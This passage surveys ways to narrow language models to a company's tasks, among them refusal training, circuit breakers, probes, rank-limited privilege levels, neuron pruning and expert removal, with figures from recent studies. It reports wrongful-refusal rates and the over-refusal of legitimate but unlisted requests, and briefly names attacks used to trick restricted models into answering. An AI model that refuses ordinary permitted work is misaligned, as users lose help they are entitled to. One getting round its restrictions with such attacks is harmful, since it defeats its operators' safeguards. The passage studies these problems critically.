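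The last method, circuit breakers, changes the model's internal activity. Let *r*(*x*) be the activity that prompt *x* produces in the original model, written as a list of numbers, and *r*′(*x*) the activity after training. For accepted prompts, training minimises the squared distance ‖*r*(*x*) − *r*′(*x*)‖², which keeps the activity close to the original. For rejected prompts, it minimises max(0, cos(*r*(*x*), *r*′(*x*))), where the cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. This reaches its minimum of zero when the new activity no longer points even partly in the old direction, and the model's answer then breaks down.

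All the training used LoRA, so a company that detaches the added weights has the full model back.

The table gives results for Mistral in two experiments. In one, the model had to accept six kinds of text task and reject mathematics and programming. In the other, it had to do the reverse. The unfamiliar requests were for question answering and general help, such as writing a recipe.

| Method | Accepted tasks wrongly refused (text) | Accepted tasks wrongly refused (maths and code) | Unfamiliar tasks refused (text) | Unfamiliar tasks refused (maths and code) |
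|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 16% | 42% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 0% | 28% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 1% | 54% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 16% | 79% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 26% | 54% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 4% | 91% | 93% |

These averages vary a lot. The probe's 19%, for instance, has a reported spread of ±21 percentage points. The system prompt also causes many of the wrongful refusals by circuit breakers, which preserve the model's existing behavior on accepted prompts, including some refusals.

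If the support company's requests were wrongly refused at the same rates as the text tasks, a probe would turn away 1.9 million of its 10 million monthly requests, and fine-tuning would turn away 100,000. These figures include only requests for tasks the company had remembered to list.

A rare use is often missing from the developer's list, so it is closer to an unfamiliar task than a listed one. Yunis and colleagues counted every refusal of an unfamiliar task as a success because they wanted a model that did only its job, but the same refusal is a loss for an Icelandic customer. A method that is better at rejecting unlisted tasks may therefore be worse for people whose legitimate needs the developer overlooked. The experiments had no category for such requests, so they don't show how to block unwanted requests while allowing the overlooked ones.

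#### Why the variety of rejected examples mattered

The best method depended on how many kinds of rejected task the model saw in training. Yunis and colleagues kept the number of rejected prompts at 2,048 and drew them from more and more kinds of task. Circuit breakers did relatively better than fine-tuning when there were few kinds, but fine-tuning was much stronger in the main experiments when there were many.

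A likely reason is that fine-tuning teaches the simplest rule that fits the examples. If all the rejected prompts ask for summaries, the model can get every example right by learning to refuse summaries, and it will still write a recipe if asked for one. If the rejected prompts also include stories, dialogues and programs, the model can more easily learn to recognise the accepted task and refuse everything else.

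Circuit breakers disturb the model's internal activity for rejected prompts and hold it steady for accepted ones, rather than training the model to recognise a request and give a set reply. The disturbance can spread to prompts that were not in the training data. With many kinds of rejected prompt, training has to redirect many different patterns at once, which Yunis and colleagues suggest is harder to optimise. They also found circuit breakers difficult to tune, since small changes in the number of training steps could make a large difference.

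Fine-tuning a model and then applying circuit breakers often but not always combined the benefits of both methods. In the experiment where the model was meant to accept mathematics and programming, the combination refused 26% of the prompts it should have accepted, more than any other method.

A company that starts from usage records has plenty of examples of requests to accept but has to find examples of requests to reject elsewhere. It might take them from a public collection of instructions, and the results above are a reason to choose a varied one. But the more varied the collection, the more likely it is to contain something that a few of the company's customers need. If the collection includes requests in Icelandic, for example, the company will train its assistant to refuse them without having decided to.

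The amount of data was less of an obstacle, since most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples. The model could learn distinctions as fine as accepting news summaries and refusing other summaries. A company could therefore set up such a restriction with little data, and repeat the training if it discovered a legitimate use it had missed.

#### Attacks and later results

A model that has only learned to refuse can still be tricked into answering. Yunis and colleagues tried to do this by inserting false system prompts, placing a forbidden request after a permitted one and having another language model search for prompts that worked. Circuit breakers and probes held up better than the other methods, but the researchers judged that no method was close to perfect. Fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's internal activity only towards the end of the prompt, while circuit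 breakers changed it throughout, which may help explain the difference.

Delcourt and colleagues later ran a smaller experiment on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights, trying to make them answer only questions on science, technology, engineering and mathematics and reject others. Prompts were unreliable and often lowered the models' scores, while fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the other subjects only modestly. A probe distinguished permitted questions from the rest with more than 90% accuracy and had little effect on the permitted subjects.

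This agrees with the IBM results but only weakly confirms them. The two models initially scored 33% and 48% on the permitted subjects, in a multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25%, so the smaller model had little ability to preserve. Telling science questions from questions on other subjects is also easier than recognising that an odd request belongs to a company's business.

#### What the refused customer sees

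A customer of a fine-tuned assistant gets a plain refusal. She does not learn why, but she knows she needs to ask somewhere else. If the company uses a probe instead, it can write the message itself and include the address of a human agent.

Circuit breakers are worse in this respect, because the answer often turns into one repeated token. The customer will probably think the service is broken and try again. A company could detect the repetition and replace it with an apology. Yunis and colleagues used such a detector to count refusals, and it made one mistake on 90 sample answers.

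Refusals are useful to the company too, because each one leaves a request in the log that the company can read later.

### Computation

Rauba and colleagues object that a filter or a refusal leaves the model able to produce the forbidden answer. An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, at least one of 300 attempts succeeds about 95% of the time.

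They propose restricting how much of the model can be used to answer each request. In their design, a monitor gathers signals about the request, which could include who sent it. An allocator uses these signals to choose a privilege level, *g*, and an enforcer runs the model at that level. In their experiments, the signals came only from the prompt.

The hard part is the enforcer. A layer in a language model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, *W*. We can write such a matrix as a product *BA*, which is the same as a sum of simpler matrices, each made by multiplying one column of *B* by the matching row of *A*. Each of these has rank one, meaning that it can push the layer's output in only one direction. The enforcer keeps the first *g* of them:

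*W*(*g*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*_g *a*_g

Here *bᵢ* is column *i* of *B*, and *aᵢ* is row *i* of *A*. Raising *g* adds directions while keeping all those available at lower levels, and the highest level runs the complete model. Rauba and colleagues call these layers Nested Least-Privilege Networks. They differ from modules trained to be switched off because no term has to correspond to a particular skill.

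The method does not save memory, because the company has to keep all the terms in case a request needs them.

#### Training the levels

Singular value decomposition is a standard way to split a trained model's matrices into ordered terms. But dropping the later terms from an ordinary model damages it severely, because it was trained with all of them present.

Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune the terms so that the model works at every level. At each step, they measure the model's error at full rank and at one lower rank chosen at random, and adjust the terms to reduce both. If *L*(*g*) is the error at level *g*, the quantity that they minimise is

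e^(−*s*_max) *L*(*r*_max) + *s*_max + e^(−*s*_g) *L*(*g*) + *s*_g

where *r*_max is the full rank, and the numbers *s* are learned during training to balance the two errors. Over many steps, all the levels get some training, without the expense of testing each one every time. After fine-tuning on general text, the model's ability to predict text stayed close to its full-rank level until the lowest ranks.

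#### How much accuracy a lower level costs

The first tests used true-or-false puzzles with adjustable difficulty, such as whether a string of brackets was balanced or whether one string contained another. Guessing would have got roughly half of them right. At full rank, Pythia-1B got 99% of the bracket puzzles and nearly all of the substring puzzles right. At a sixteenth of that rank, it got 87% and 76%. On puzzles that compared the lengths of two strings, Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 99% to 71%.

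The reduction lowered accuracy much less on easy puzzles than on hard ones, so an allocator can start every request at the lowest rank and raise it while the model is uncertain. Uncertainty is measured as one minus the probability the model gives its most likely answer. With this method, Qwen reached 90% accuracy on the substring puzzles at an average rank of 178 out of 896. Using one well-chosen rank of 299 for all puzzles gave 93%.

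The model used a fifth of its rank on average, but it was about ten percentage points less accurate than when run in full. Some of that loss was intended, because the researchers averaged results across accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. The company would also pay for extra computation, because an uncertain request goes through the model several times.

An allocator that relies on uncertainty might serve rare uses quite well. If the model is uncertain about an Icelandic question, the allocator raises the level and the model tries again. But a wrong answer given with high confidence reaches the customer without a second attempt. The same rule is a poor safeguard against attackers, because a difficult harmful request would also get a higher level. To prevent this, the allocator needs some information about risk as well as difficulty.

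#### Suppressing chemistry

Lowering the rank everywhere weakens a model overall. To suppress a chosen subject, Rauba and colleagues looked for places in the model where a lower rank would hurt that subject more than others. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B and exam questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics.

They first lowered the rank of one part of the network at a time. Most of these changes had no significant effect, but a few damaged particular subjects. A search program then combined the promising changes, adding one per round for up to nine rounds and keeping the eight best combinations each time. Each combination's score was the average accuracy on the subjects to preserve minus twice the average accuracy on the subjects to suppress, with a heavy penalty if accuracy on any preserved subject fell by more than one percentage point.

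The search found settings that lowered accuracy in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, with limited loss of accuracy in the other subjects. This is a promising way to restrict a chosen skill, and the company could undo the restriction by raising the ranks again.

The penalty protects only the subjects on the list, so the search would accept a setting that ruined a rarely used ability, such as the model's Icelandic, as long as the preserved exam scores held up. A company that uses this method has to test every ability it wants to keep. That requires a complete list of legitimate uses, which its logs can't provide.

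#### Whether the capability is really gone

Rauba and colleagues also checked whether a low rank hides a capability or disables it. They told Pythia-1B to refuse the bracket puzzles and write a poem about the moon instead, then trained a probe to read the correct answer from the model's internal activity. At high ranks the probe succeeded, so the model was still computing the answer while refusing to give it. At ranks of 64 or less, the probe did little better than chance.

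The researchers conclude that a low rank removes the ability itself. The evidence is fairly good for the bracket puzzles, although a more powerful probe might have found something that this simple one missed. The bracket experiment doesn't show whether the model also lost its chemistry ability, because it lowered the rank generally, while the chemistry experiment lowered it only in selected places. Chemistry knowledge may be stored in several parts of the network, and the researchers acknowledge that reducing the rank of one layer might not remove a capability completely.

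They also caution that people may recover suppressed capabilities through persistent prompting or fine-tuning, and that their method does not guarantee safety by itself. Fine-tuning is not a danger while the model stays on the company's servers and customers can only send it requests. But someone who steals the model gets all the terms of every matrix and can run it at full rank.

A customer restricted by mistake is worse off here than with a refusal, because the assistant may give her a poorer answer without telling her it is running at a low level. The company could reduce the problem by recording the level with each answer and telling customers when it has limited the model. To find mistaken restrictions, it would also have to compare some answers with the full model's.

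### Different access for different people

Restrictions can differ between users. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a model that explains sensitive chemical hazards to researchers with clearance but not to the general public. One set of weights could serve both groups, with the allocator choosing a higher level for the researchers. A provider can also give users different tool permissions or let some accounts past the answer filter.

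Tiers like these are based on risk rather than on how often people use a capability. They would let the company's few Icelandic customers keep their access, which a rule based on usage would remove, because an answer about an invoice is no more dangerous in Icelandic. The company might still worry about attackers who use the language to get around its safeguards. It would also have good reason to limit how much the agent can pay out in refunds without approval, even if customers ask for refunds every day.

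A rule that restricts access based on risk will wrongly block some people who have a good reason to use something dangerous, such as a chemist without clearance who needs to store a hazardous substance safely. She can get access by proving who she is, even if few other people make the same request. But this takes time, and some people with legitimate needs will have no institution to vouch for them.

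Rauba and colleagues warn that the same technology could support opaque censorship or discriminatory tiers of access, and they recommend checking how restrictions affect different groups of users. The support company would do this by comparing refusals and answer quality across languages.

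## Pruning weights that the recorded tasks do not need

Unlike the restrictions described so far, pruning deletes weights. It is the most direct way to shrink a model based on a usage log, because the log can serve as the calibration set.

The support company would run a sample of ordinary requests, with good answers, through the model. It would score each part of the model by how much the answers depend on it, delete the lowest-scoring parts, and briefly train what remains on similar text. This last step, which researchers call recovery training, lets the remaining weights take over some of the work of the deleted ones.

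Removing scattered single weights usually harms a model less than removing whole neurons, but a computer needs special software or hardware to benefit from the missing weights. Removing whole neurons makes the weight matrices smaller, which saves memory on any machine.

### Scoring a part by what happens without it

The most direct way to score a part is to try the model without it. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, call the result an ablation score. Let *L*(*x*) be the model's error on example *x*, and *L*₋g(*x*) its error with part *g* switched off. The score is the size of the average difference over the sample:

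*s*_g = | average of (*L*(*x*) − *L*₋g(*x*)) |

A part scores zero if removing it changes nothing. The score measures the size of the change regardless of its sign, so a neuron that makes the answers worse also gets a high score and stays in the model.

A language model has too many neurons to switch off one at a time, so Michaud and colleagues estimate the score from the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the error falls by 0.2 for each unit that the weight rises. Setting the weight to zero lowers it by 0.5, so the error should rise by about 0.1. Adding up these estimates for all the weights *θᵢ* in a part gives its attribution score:

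*ŝ*_g = | Σ (∂*L*/∂*θᵢ*) × (−*θᵢ*) |

The developer can score every part after calculating the gradient once. But the estimate assumes that the error keeps changing at the same rate until the weight reaches zero. Michaud and colleagues tested the estimate on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. The logarithms of the estimated and measured scores had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for the channels that carry information from layer to layer, so the estimate was almost useless for those channels.

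### An example with four neurons

Suppose a model has four neurons and two tasks, answering billing questions in English and in Icelandic. The table gives invented figures for how much the error on each task rises when one neuron is removed.

| Neuron | English | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The company's sample contains only English, so its scores are those in the English column. The company deletes D first, which does almost no harm in either language. To halve the model, it also has to delete C, which has the next-lowest score. If the effects add up, the error rises by 0.07 in English and by 1.21 in Icelandic. The company's tests also come from the log, so they will show that the smaller model works almost as well as the original and will miss the harm in Icelandic.

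Adding a few Icelandic requests to the sample would not save C. If a share *q* of the sample is Icelandic, C scores 0.05(1 − *q*) + 1.20*q* and B scores 0.40(1 − *q*) + 0.50*q*, so C scores higher than B only when *q* is more than a third. In the company's real traffic the share is one in a million, so Icelandic has practically no effect on the scores if the sample matches that traffic. To protect a rare use, the company has to know that it exists and make it a far larger share of the sample than it is of the traffic.

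Pruning keeps B because the model needs it for English, so part of what the model uses for Icelandic remains. An Icelandic customer would get worse answers, but the company could not claim to have removed the language.

### Wanda and SparseGPT

Two well-known methods prune single weights with a small calibration set and no retraining. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) prunes a model one layer at a time. It records the inputs that reach a layer as the model processes the calibration set, then looks for a matrix with many zeros that turns those inputs into nearly the same outputs. When the algorithm deletes a weight, it adjusts other weights in the same row to compensate. For example, if two inputs usually rise and fall together, it can delete the weight on one and adjust the weight on the other to make up for it. Frantar and Alistarh set half or more of the weights to zero in models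 with about 175 billion weights, in under 4.5 hours and with little loss of accuracy.

Wanda, the method that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, prunes weights without adjusting those that remain. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the overall strength of its input across the calibration set, then deletes the lowest-scoring incoming weights of each neuron. A weight of 2 on an input of about 0.1 scores about 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of about 10 scores about 5. Pruning by size alone would delete the weight of 0.5, whereas Wanda deletes the weight of 2. Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of Wanda's if one ignores a small stabilising term and correlations between inputs.

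The full 7-billion-weight LLaMA model averaged 60.0% on seven general tests. After Wanda deleted half its weights, it averaged 54.2%, compared with 46.9% after pruning by size alone. The 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 lost almost no accuracy, and Frantar and Alistarh also found that larger models tolerate more pruning.

In these comparisons, both methods used 128 passages of general web text to preserve the model's general abilities. If the company used its own log instead, inputs that are strong only in Icelandic text would look weak, and Wanda would delete the weights applied to them. SparseGPT's adjustments could do further damage, because inputs that are correlated in English may not be in Icelandic. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) argues that the content of such a small sample can matter a good deal.

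### Pruning a named capability

Pruning with a log is a form of passive scoping. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, developed an active version called selective pruning. It requires a second sample that shows the unwanted capability. They measure a neuron's importance to a sample by its average activity, ignoring the sign, and calculate

score = importance to the unwanted sample / (importance to the rest + *ε*)

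where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They delete the neurons with the highest scores.

We can try this on the four neurons by using the figures in the table as importances and treating Icelandic as unwanted. C scores 24, B 1.25, D 0.5 and A 0.11, so selective pruning deletes C and then B, whereas passive pruning deleted D and then C. D does almost nothing in either language, so deleting it saves memory but does nothing to remove Icelandic. Deleting B removes more of the Icelandic but also damages the English.

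Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove programming ability from several older models by deleting 2% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers at each of 50 steps. They recalculated the neurons' scores after each step because another part of a network sometimes takes over the function of a deleted part. In the 6.7-billion-weight OPT model, deletions that reduced accuracy at predicting code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on other text by 5%. Deleting enough neurons to reduce code accuracy by about 80% reduced accuracy on other text by 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

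Feed-forward neurons were more specialised than attention neurons in some models, but barely so in Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons, makes neurons more specialised. OPT's developers used dropout in the feed-forward layers, while Pythia's developers did not use it.

The researchers expected pruning to remove an ability more thoroughly than other methods of controlling a model, but because of the cost, they did not test how much training would restore it. They also could not tell whether the models had lost their knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out like code. A later study, *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026), used pruning to make models forget chosen facts in several languages and found that the pruning also affected a non-negligible amount of other knowledge.

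### Entangled skills

Pruning can remove a skill cleanly only if the skill has neurons of its own. Michaud and colleagues studied this in small networks with exactly defined skills. Each input was a string of zeros and ones. The first few digits selected some of the later digits, and the network had to decide whether the number of ones among those was odd. A simple skill covered three digits, and a composite skill combined three simple skills, so it covered nine digits.

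In one experiment, researchers trained networks on six simple skills and two composite skills that shared no digits. They then scored the neurons on the first composite skill alone and pruned the network, hoping to keep that skill and remove the second. Accuracy on the first skill fell quickly, but another 1,000 steps of training could restore it even after fairly heavy pruning. That is too little training to learn the skill from scratch, so the pruned network must have kept part of what it used before.

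The researchers then tested how much of the second skill remained. They pruned as heavily as they could while still being able to restore the first skill to 98% accuracy. In many networks, a little training on the second skill partly restored it. Michaud and colleagues call such skills entangled. Some neurons had high ablation scores for both skills, so deleting them would have harmed the skill the researchers wanted to keep. The degree of entanglement depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks the same procedure removed the second skill completely.

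#### The group-lasso penalty

To separate entangled skills, Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the first composite skill while penalising it for every neuron it used. Training minimised

*L* + *λ* Σ_g √(Σ *θᵢ*²)

The inner sum covers all the weights of one neuron, the outer sum covers all the neurons, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, which is known as group lasso. A neuron with two weights, 3 and 4, adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the sum. Halving both weights lowers the sum by 2.5, and reducing them from there to zero lowers it by another 2.5, so the pressure to shrink stays the same as the weights approach zero. A neuron keeps its weights only if they lower the error on the wanted skill by enough to offset the penalty. Neurons that serve only the other skill don't lower that error, so their weights shrink towards zero.

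After 10,000 steps with *λ* = 0.001, the researchers could prune more of the network without losing the first skill. They could no longer recover the second skill at any level of pruning. For these toy networks, this is close to what the support company would want, because the extra training used only examples of the skill to keep.

### Why not train a narrow model from scratch?

The company could avoid entanglement by training a small model only on its own tasks. In another experiment with strings of digits, Michaud and colleagues found a reason this can fail.

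They used four simple skills of four digits each, and a composite skill that covered all 16. When the training data contained equal numbers of examples of all five skills, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite skill within two billion examples, and those that succeeded typically needed no more than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite skill, none of the 40 learned it within two billion examples.

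This is probably because a network with broad training computes the four simple answers in its first layer and combines them in the second, so it has to solve a problem with four inputs instead of 16. A network trained only on the composite skill gets no help in finding these intermediate answers, and learning the rule for 16 digits directly is extremely hard. The number of layers also mattered. With one hidden layer instead of two, 19 of 40 networks succeeded, and they learned more slowly.

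If real skills depend on one another like this, a usage log is a poor guide to what a model should learn, because it records the tasks that customers ask for and omits the simpler ones that a model has to master first. Nobody asks the support assistant to add two numbers, but it may need practice at addition before it can learn to explain a bill. Training a model broadly and then pruning it avoids this problem. The same problem may partly explain why the model in *Exclusive Unlearning* that learned from domain data alone never produced basic language.

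Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is fairly contrived and that the effect may not be as strong in real tasks. They note that self-driving cars, for example, do not need training on a broad collection of text.

### Even digits and Python

Michaud and colleagues next compared pruning with other ways of making a small, specialised model. One was distillation, in which a small model is trained to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible answer.

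They started with handwritten digits and chose recognising the even ones as the narrow task. Their general network recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. They wanted a much smaller network with 97% accuracy on even digits and tried four methods: training from scratch, distillation, pruning with group lasso, and attribution pruning followed by recovery training. Both pruning methods generally needed fewer examples than the other two methods to produce a network of a given size. Training from scratch and distillation could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, but aggressive pruning could. Group lasso was very sensitive to its settings.

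For language models, the narrow task was predicting the text of Python programs. Deleting neurons from Llama-3.2-1B raised the error quickly, but further training on Python brought it back down. Group lasso made the model easier to prune but slightly less accurate. Pruning without it and then training further seemed more efficient. The researchers compared this simpler method with training new models from scratch and with distilling them from Llama-3.1-8B. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning produced the lowest error. They call the finding tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model size.

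*Small LLMs* (2026) also finds that pruning beats training from scratch when a strong large model is available and training data is limited. It cites earlier work in which networks trained from scratch did as well as networks pruned by removing whole structures and then fine-tuned, so pruning's advantage probably depends on how much training the small model gets.

These experiments are good evidence that a company with a general model can cheaply make a smaller one that works on its task, but not that the smaller model has lost its other abilities. Michaud and colleagues tested the digit networks only on even digits and the language models only on Python, and they acknowledge that they should have measured the other abilities too. The pruned digit networks might still have recognised a 7, and the pruned Llama might still have written English prose.

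#### Random pruning did as well

Michaud and colleagues also deleted randomly chosen parts of Llama-3.2-1B. At first the randomly pruned model did worse than one pruned by attribution score, but recovery training closed the gap. In one comparison, they deleted half the neurons and a fifth of the channels between layers. By the time the model pruned by score had returned to the original error of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model's error was 1.301.

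They conclude that Llama does not seem to have separate neurons for Python and for everything else, or at least that such neurons were not found using attribution scores. The scores may be part of the reason, since they were nearly useless for the channels between layers.

If this holds for other tasks, the log is valuable mainly as training text, because the recovery training matters more than the choice of neurons to delete. The model's ability in Icelandic would then depend less on which neurons the company chose than on how much of the language remained after random deletion and further training on English.

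### Which text to use at each step

Other researchers have found that the choice of which parts to prune does matter, at least with less recovery training. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) used a score much like the attribution score to prune Llama models, with 32 examples from each collection of text. To recover performance, they then distilled from a larger model on 1.5 million tokens from each collection. Their narrow task was school mathematics.

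Mathematics problems, alone or mixed with general text, were the best guide to which parts of the model to keep. For recovery after pruning, general instructions and their answers worked better than mathematics problems, even when the researchers tested the model on mathematics. Salim and colleagues argue that pruning had damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, so it often failed to answer in the expected form even though it still had the relevant knowledge.

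Recovery training raised average scores only slightly, by 0.010 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with general instructions and by 0.005 with mathematics alone. The researchers ran each training once and tested only one narrow task, so this is weak evidence for using general instructions. The support company could still try this approach at little cost, by pruning with its log and then training for recovery on a broad collection of instructions. Broad recovery text might also help some rare uses, but the study did not test that.

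They also found that the importance of the remaining parts changes as pruning proceeds. After deleting 10% of the parts, they scored the rest again, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.95–0.98 with the old one. After deleting half, the correlation was 0.69–0.77. A company that wants to prune heavily should therefore do it in several rounds and rescore the parts after each one.

Pruning a model to preserve one task sometimes preserves others. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) pruned LLaMA3-8B with data from one test and measured it on others. Several tests could substitute for one another, with the model reaching at least 90% of the score it got when pruned with a test's own data. No other test met that threshold for MMLU, which covers knowledge in 57 subjects, or for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Pruning with a log full of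 billing questions might therefore preserve some unrecorded tasks, but the company should not count on it to preserve broad knowledge.

### How much pruning a specialised model tolerates

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, pruned Qwen2.5 models already specialised in mathematics or programming. They scored each feed-forward neuron by subtracting its average activity on question answering and dialogue from its average activity on the target task, then dividing the difference by how much its activity varied. They deleted the neurons with the lowest scores, then fine-tuned the models on the target task with LoRA. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

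| Neurons deleted | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84% | 85% | 63% |
| 10% | 92%, then 93% | 82%, then 82% | 79%, then 82% | 45%, then 51% |
| 20% | 86%, then 88% | 69%, then 74% | 66%, then 78% | 33%, then 45% |
| 35% | 58%, then 74% | 22%, then 51% | 43%, then 68% | 7%, then 31% |

The researchers put the limit at about 15–20% of the neurons, after which accuracy fell more steeply. The small programming model already performed poorly at 10%. Deleting 20% of the 7B model's neurons reduced the memory it needed from 14.3 to 12.2 gigabytes and made it generate text about 11% faster.

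Before fine-tuning, this method always beat random deletion. When Siam and colleagues instead deleted the highest-scoring neurons, the models could no longer do the target task at all once about 10% were deleted, while question answering and dialogue stayed relatively stable. This suggests more specialisation than Michaud and colleagues found in Llama. However, Siam and colleagues used models that were already specialised, and they did not report whether random deletion performed as well after fine-tuning.

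Unlike most of these studies, this one also measured the effect on unwanted tasks, in this case question answering and dialogue. Deleting the lowest-scoring neurons changed the answers on these tasks more than deleting random neurons did. The researchers measured how similar the answers were to the original model's, which does not show how many of the new answers were wrong. They also did not test any task that was neither a target nor a named distraction, and a forgotten rare use would be such a task.

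The score is a problem for shared abilities, since the method may delete a neuron that the target task uses heavily just because other tasks use it more. A neuron with average activity of 0.5 on the target task and 0.8 on the others can get the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4, because the difference is the same.

A pruned model can also be less usable than its accuracy suggests. After the researchers deleted 30% of the neurons in the larger mathematics model, it still got 69% of the problems right, but almost every answer ended by repeating itself endlessly. Fine-tuning reduced this to 23% of answers. The support company would have to test for such failures separately, or add a program to cut off the repetition.

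Removing whole layers can sometimes improve a model's accuracy. Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026), in *TAPIOCA*, chose layers to remove for a particular task. Removing them did not help on familiar kinds of input but consistently improved accuracy on unfamiliar ones. They explain that some layers distort the model's internal representation of unfamiliar inputs. Such pruning might help a customer with an oddly worded billing question, but the finding concerns unusual inputs to the chosen task and does not show that other tasks are unharmed.

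The evidence closest to a company's product comes from Amazon's smart-home business. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang and Lange (2026) pruned four models, fine-tuned them and tested them on more than 19,500 examples of operating household devices. Ordinary models tolerated a little pruning but got sharply worse with more, while mixture-of-experts models tolerated much more. The models got specifics wrong before they got the general intent wrong, so a pruned assistant might correctly identify a request to dim a light but pick the wrong lamp. Heavily pruned ordinary models could also start systematically refusing legitimate requests, despite the fine-tuning.

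## Removing little-used experts from mixture-of-experts models

In Amazon's smart-home tests, mixture-of-experts models tolerated heavy pruning much better than ordinary models. Their usage is also easy to count, because a router sends each token to particular experts and a developer can record which ones. Deleting the rarely used experts is the most literal form of usage-based removal. The support company would run its log through the model, count the tokens each expert processed and delete the experts with the lowest counts.

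Removing experts mainly saves memory, since every expert has to be loaded in case the router selects it. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion weights, takes up about 750 gigabytes even in a compact number format. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran the full model on two servers with eight processors each. With half the experts deleted, the model fitted on one server and produced about three times as much text for the same amount of memory.

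### Scoring the experts in one layer

For each token *x*, the router scores every expert in the layer, selects the best few and gives each selected expert a weight *gᵢ*. If *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, a list of numbers, the layer computes

*y* = Σ *gᵢ* *Eᵢ*(*x*)

The other experts have a weight of zero and do no work on that token.

An expert's frequency is the number of tokens for which the router selected it. Its gating score is the sum of the weights the router gave it on those tokens. Neither accounts for the expert's output. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, REAP, which multiplies the expert's weight on each token by the size of its output, then averages the result over the tokens the expert processed.

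Suppose a layer has eight experts, the router selects two per token, and the log contains 1,000 tokens, for a total of 2,000 selections. The figures in the table are invented, and each expert's outputs are all the same size to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Expert | Frequency | Average weight | Gating score | Output size | REAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 0.60 | 312 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
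| 2 | 430 | 0.50 | 215 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 350 | 0.50 | 175 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 280 | 0.45 | 126 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.40 | 80 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 120 | 0.40 | 48 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 80 | 0.35 | 28 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.80 | 16 | 5.0 | 4.00 |

Pruning a quarter of the layer's experts by frequency or gating score removes experts 7 and 8, whereas REAP removes 4 and 6. Expert 8 processed only 2% of the tokens, but it supplied most of the layer's output for them. REAP keeps it because it averages each expert's contribution over only the tokens that expert processed, and this average, unlike a sum, does not shrink when the expert is rarely selected.

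But if expert 8 works only on Icelandic and the sample contains no Icelandic, REAP has no data to average for that expert and no basis for keeping it.

### Where the tokens go after deletion

When a developer deletes an expert, the router usually sends its tokens to the next-best one. Suppose the router gives four experts probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and uses the top two. If the developer deletes the first expert, the token goes to the second and third. The developer can keep their weights at 0.3 and 0.2, or rescale the three remaining probabilities to sum to 1, which raises the two weights to 0.5 and 0.33.

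Ali and colleagues compared deleting experts with and without rescaling on four models. With half the experts deleted, each model did better with the option that matched its router's training. In the two models trained without rescaling, adding it lowered average accuracy by 0.8 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the number of experts deleted.

A developer can also replace a deleted expert with its average output on the calibration set. Sending the deleted expert's inputs to the most similar surviving expert did worse than ordinary rerouting on all four models. In two of those models, Ali and colleagues looked for surviving experts whose outputs, once rescaled and shifted, could approximate a deleted expert's. They found one for at most 3 of 832 deleted experts, so the deleted experts were not simply spare copies.

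### Rarely used but essential

Hardly any experts are completely idle. In three of the models that Ali and colleagues studied, every expert processed part of a sample of about 131,000 tokens. In the fourth, IBM's Granite, nine of 1,280 experts received none of about four million tokens. This is partly because developers usually train these models with a penalty for uneven use, to keep the hardware busy, as *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (Salim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Deleting half the experts therefore removes parts that the model uses.

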